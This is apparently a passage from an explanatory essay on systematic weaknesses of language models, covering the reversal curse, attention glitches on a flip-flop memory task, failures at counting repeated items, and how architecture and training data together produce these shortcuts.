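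The methods that worked may not have produced a more general understanding either. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse, and found no special link between them. The models seem to have stored the two separately, although the tests could have missed a more complicated connection.

Training on more ordinary text will fix the reversal curse for only some facts. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that it persists even with trillions of training tokens, because a few facts are very common in text and most are rare. A rare fact may appear in only one order, however large the corpus. They trained models on every text a second time with the words in reverse, keeping names and similar phrases intact, and this greatly improved answers to reversed questions.

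The 2026 tests used a small open model, Gemma-3 4B, so they don't show how often leading models still fail this way. Those models can search the web or recall related facts while reasoning, which puts the needed fact into the prompt, where the reversal curse doesn't apply. That probably hides many failures without changing how the model stores what it learns.

### Remembering a single bit

Most language models are transformers. Their attention mechanism scores the earlier tokens and averages their contents, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tested this mechanism on a task that needs only one bit of memory.

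Each sequence alternates between an instruction and a 0 or 1. The model must remember the digit after "write" and can disregard the digit after "ignore". After "read", it must give the digit from the most recent "write", so the correct way to finish "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read" is 0.

Small transformers trained on sequences of 512 symbols, in which about 80% of the instructions were "ignore", seemed to learn the task perfectly. But when the share of "ignore" rose to 98% or fell to 10%, they made scattered errors that varied between training runs. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a stored memory after every symbol, made no errors in any of 100 runs and needed only a twentieth as much training data.

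The rare cases were very rare in training. About 10% of the training instructions were "write", so the chance that none of the previous 100 instructions was a "write" is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003%

In the test with 98% "ignore", only 1% of instructions were "write", so the chance of 100 instructions in a row without a write rises to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A read that depends on such a distant write is about 14,000 times as common in that test as in the training data. By the same arithmetic, though, the 16 million training sequences that the researchers released would still include about 7,000 such reads. A few thousand examples are evidently not always enough when they make up such a small share of the data.

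The researchers trained 10,625 transformers with a wide range of settings. Some settings cut the errors at least tenfold, but only training on a mixture that included many of the rare sequences came close to eliminating them. In six of 25 runs with that mixture, the researchers found no errors. More of the original data, longer training and larger networks helped much less.

Liu and colleagues also prove a few things about the task. A transformer with two layers can do it perfectly, so the failures don't come from a lack of capacity. They also prove that attention becomes diluted over long sequences if the network's weights stay within fixed limits. Suppose the right token scores m points higher than each of n others. Its share of the attention is

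eᵐ / (eᵐ + n)

With m = 5, the right token gets 75% of the attention among 50 others, but only 23% among 500. Dilution can't explain the errors in sequences with few "ignore" instructions, where the latest write is usually close but the network has to pick it out from many earlier writes. A proof for a simplified one-layer network shows that even attention that selects a single token can confidently choose the wrong one unless the weights satisfy an exact condition.

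Liu and colleagues observed faulty solutions in the networks they trained, but did not prove that training must produce them. They saw similar rare errors in language models with around ten billion parameters, and hypothesize that such glitches cause some of the reasoning mistakes of language models in general. That hypothesis would be hard to test without access to the training data. The errors are too scattered to be a blind spot as clear as KataGo's, though they cluster in sequences that are rare in training.

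### Losing count

Counting identical items is a harder test of memory, and current models fail it at modest lengths. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on strings such as "a, a, a", asking how many items each contained. A typical model answered correctly up to a certain length and soon after that was almost always wrong. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5's limit was about 317. The models had no tools, and the task would be trivial for a model that could run code.

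Across models released in different years, the median limit rose only 1.6-fold while the amount of text that models can read at once rose about 80-fold. Turning on reasoning left the median limit unchanged across the 77 models with a reasoning mode, although they typically used over 200 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan think this is because a written note such as "30 so far" doesn't help when the items all look alike, since the model can't find its place again. Models also lose track of the chessboard when they follow a game, but its state, like the letters of a word, is easier to list.

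How high a model can count also depends on the format of the list. One leading model counted up to 89 letters separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs. A general method of counting would not depend on the separator.

Even when Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the string without counting anything, both began to make mistakes after a few hundred items.

Dai and Fan cite earlier work that traces both kinds of error to representational collapse, in which long repetitive inputs become nearly identical inside the network. For example, suppose a network spreads its attention evenly over a start marker and n identical items, so the marker's share is 1/(n + 1). Adding an eleventh item lowers that share from 0.0909 to 0.0833, but adding a 501st lowers it only from 0.001996 to 0.001992. Some models use numbers with fewer than three significant digits, so rounding would usually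 erase the second difference.

Real networks have other ways to represent a count, and most models fail well before 500 items, so rounding can't be the whole explanation. Dai and Fan report measured limits and say that no theoretical result predicts or rules out counting at any particular length.

Some models keep count correctly and go wrong only when they give the answer. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) examined Qwen 2.5-32B on short lists of common words, each a single token. A simple readout from inside the network gave the right length at least 85% of the time for all but one length. Yet the model's own answers at three odd lengths were right at most 25% of the time. For 11 words, it typically answered 12. Neither tokenization nor a failure to keep count can explain this. One guess is that lists of 12 are more common in human writing.

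### How design and data interact

The flip-flop experiments separate the effects of design and data more cleanly than anything in Go. The transformers made errors after training on the same kind of sequences as the LSTM, which made none. Adding the rare sequences to the transformer's training data removed most of its errors. Since changing either the design or the data fixed most of the problem, the errors can't be attributed to only one of them.

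A network's design affects which method it learns most easily, and its training data determine how much that method's mistakes add to the training loss. For an LSTM, the easiest method is probably to hold the digit until the next write, which works at any distance. A transformer can instead learn attention that is just sharp enough for the distances common in training. Both methods give the right answer on almost all the training data, so training does little to favour the better one.

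Wu explains KataGo's errors in the same way, as the result of adding up liberties along a chain, which works for nearly every chain but fails for one that forms a ring. In both cases, more ordinary data mostly reinforces the shortcut, while data from the rare class penalises it. Answering "1" to questions about letters is a cruder shortcut. Glitch tokens and the reversal curse don't involve shortcuts. Glitch tokens fail because the model has had no training on them, and the reversal curse arises because training never requires the model to produce the reverse answer.

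A new design helps only if it makes the right method easier than the shortcut. For example, the vision transformer trained on Go still misjudged rings. A design that suits one task may also be worse at others. Liu and colleagues note that recurrent networks such as LSTMs may also fail when the gap between writing and reading is extremely long.

This makes it hard for broad pretraining to remove such failures on its own. All the text in a varied corpus still passes through the same tokenizer, left-to-right objective and attention mechanism. Variety helps where it happens to include cases that expose a shortcut, such as words spelled out letter by letter or facts stated in both orders.

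Unlike KataGo, language models can often turn a task they do badly into one they do well, by spelling out a word before counting its letters or looking up a fact before reversing it. Human text contains many examples of people working this way, so broad pretraining may partly explain this ability. But developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and none of these experiments separates the effects of the two kinds of training.
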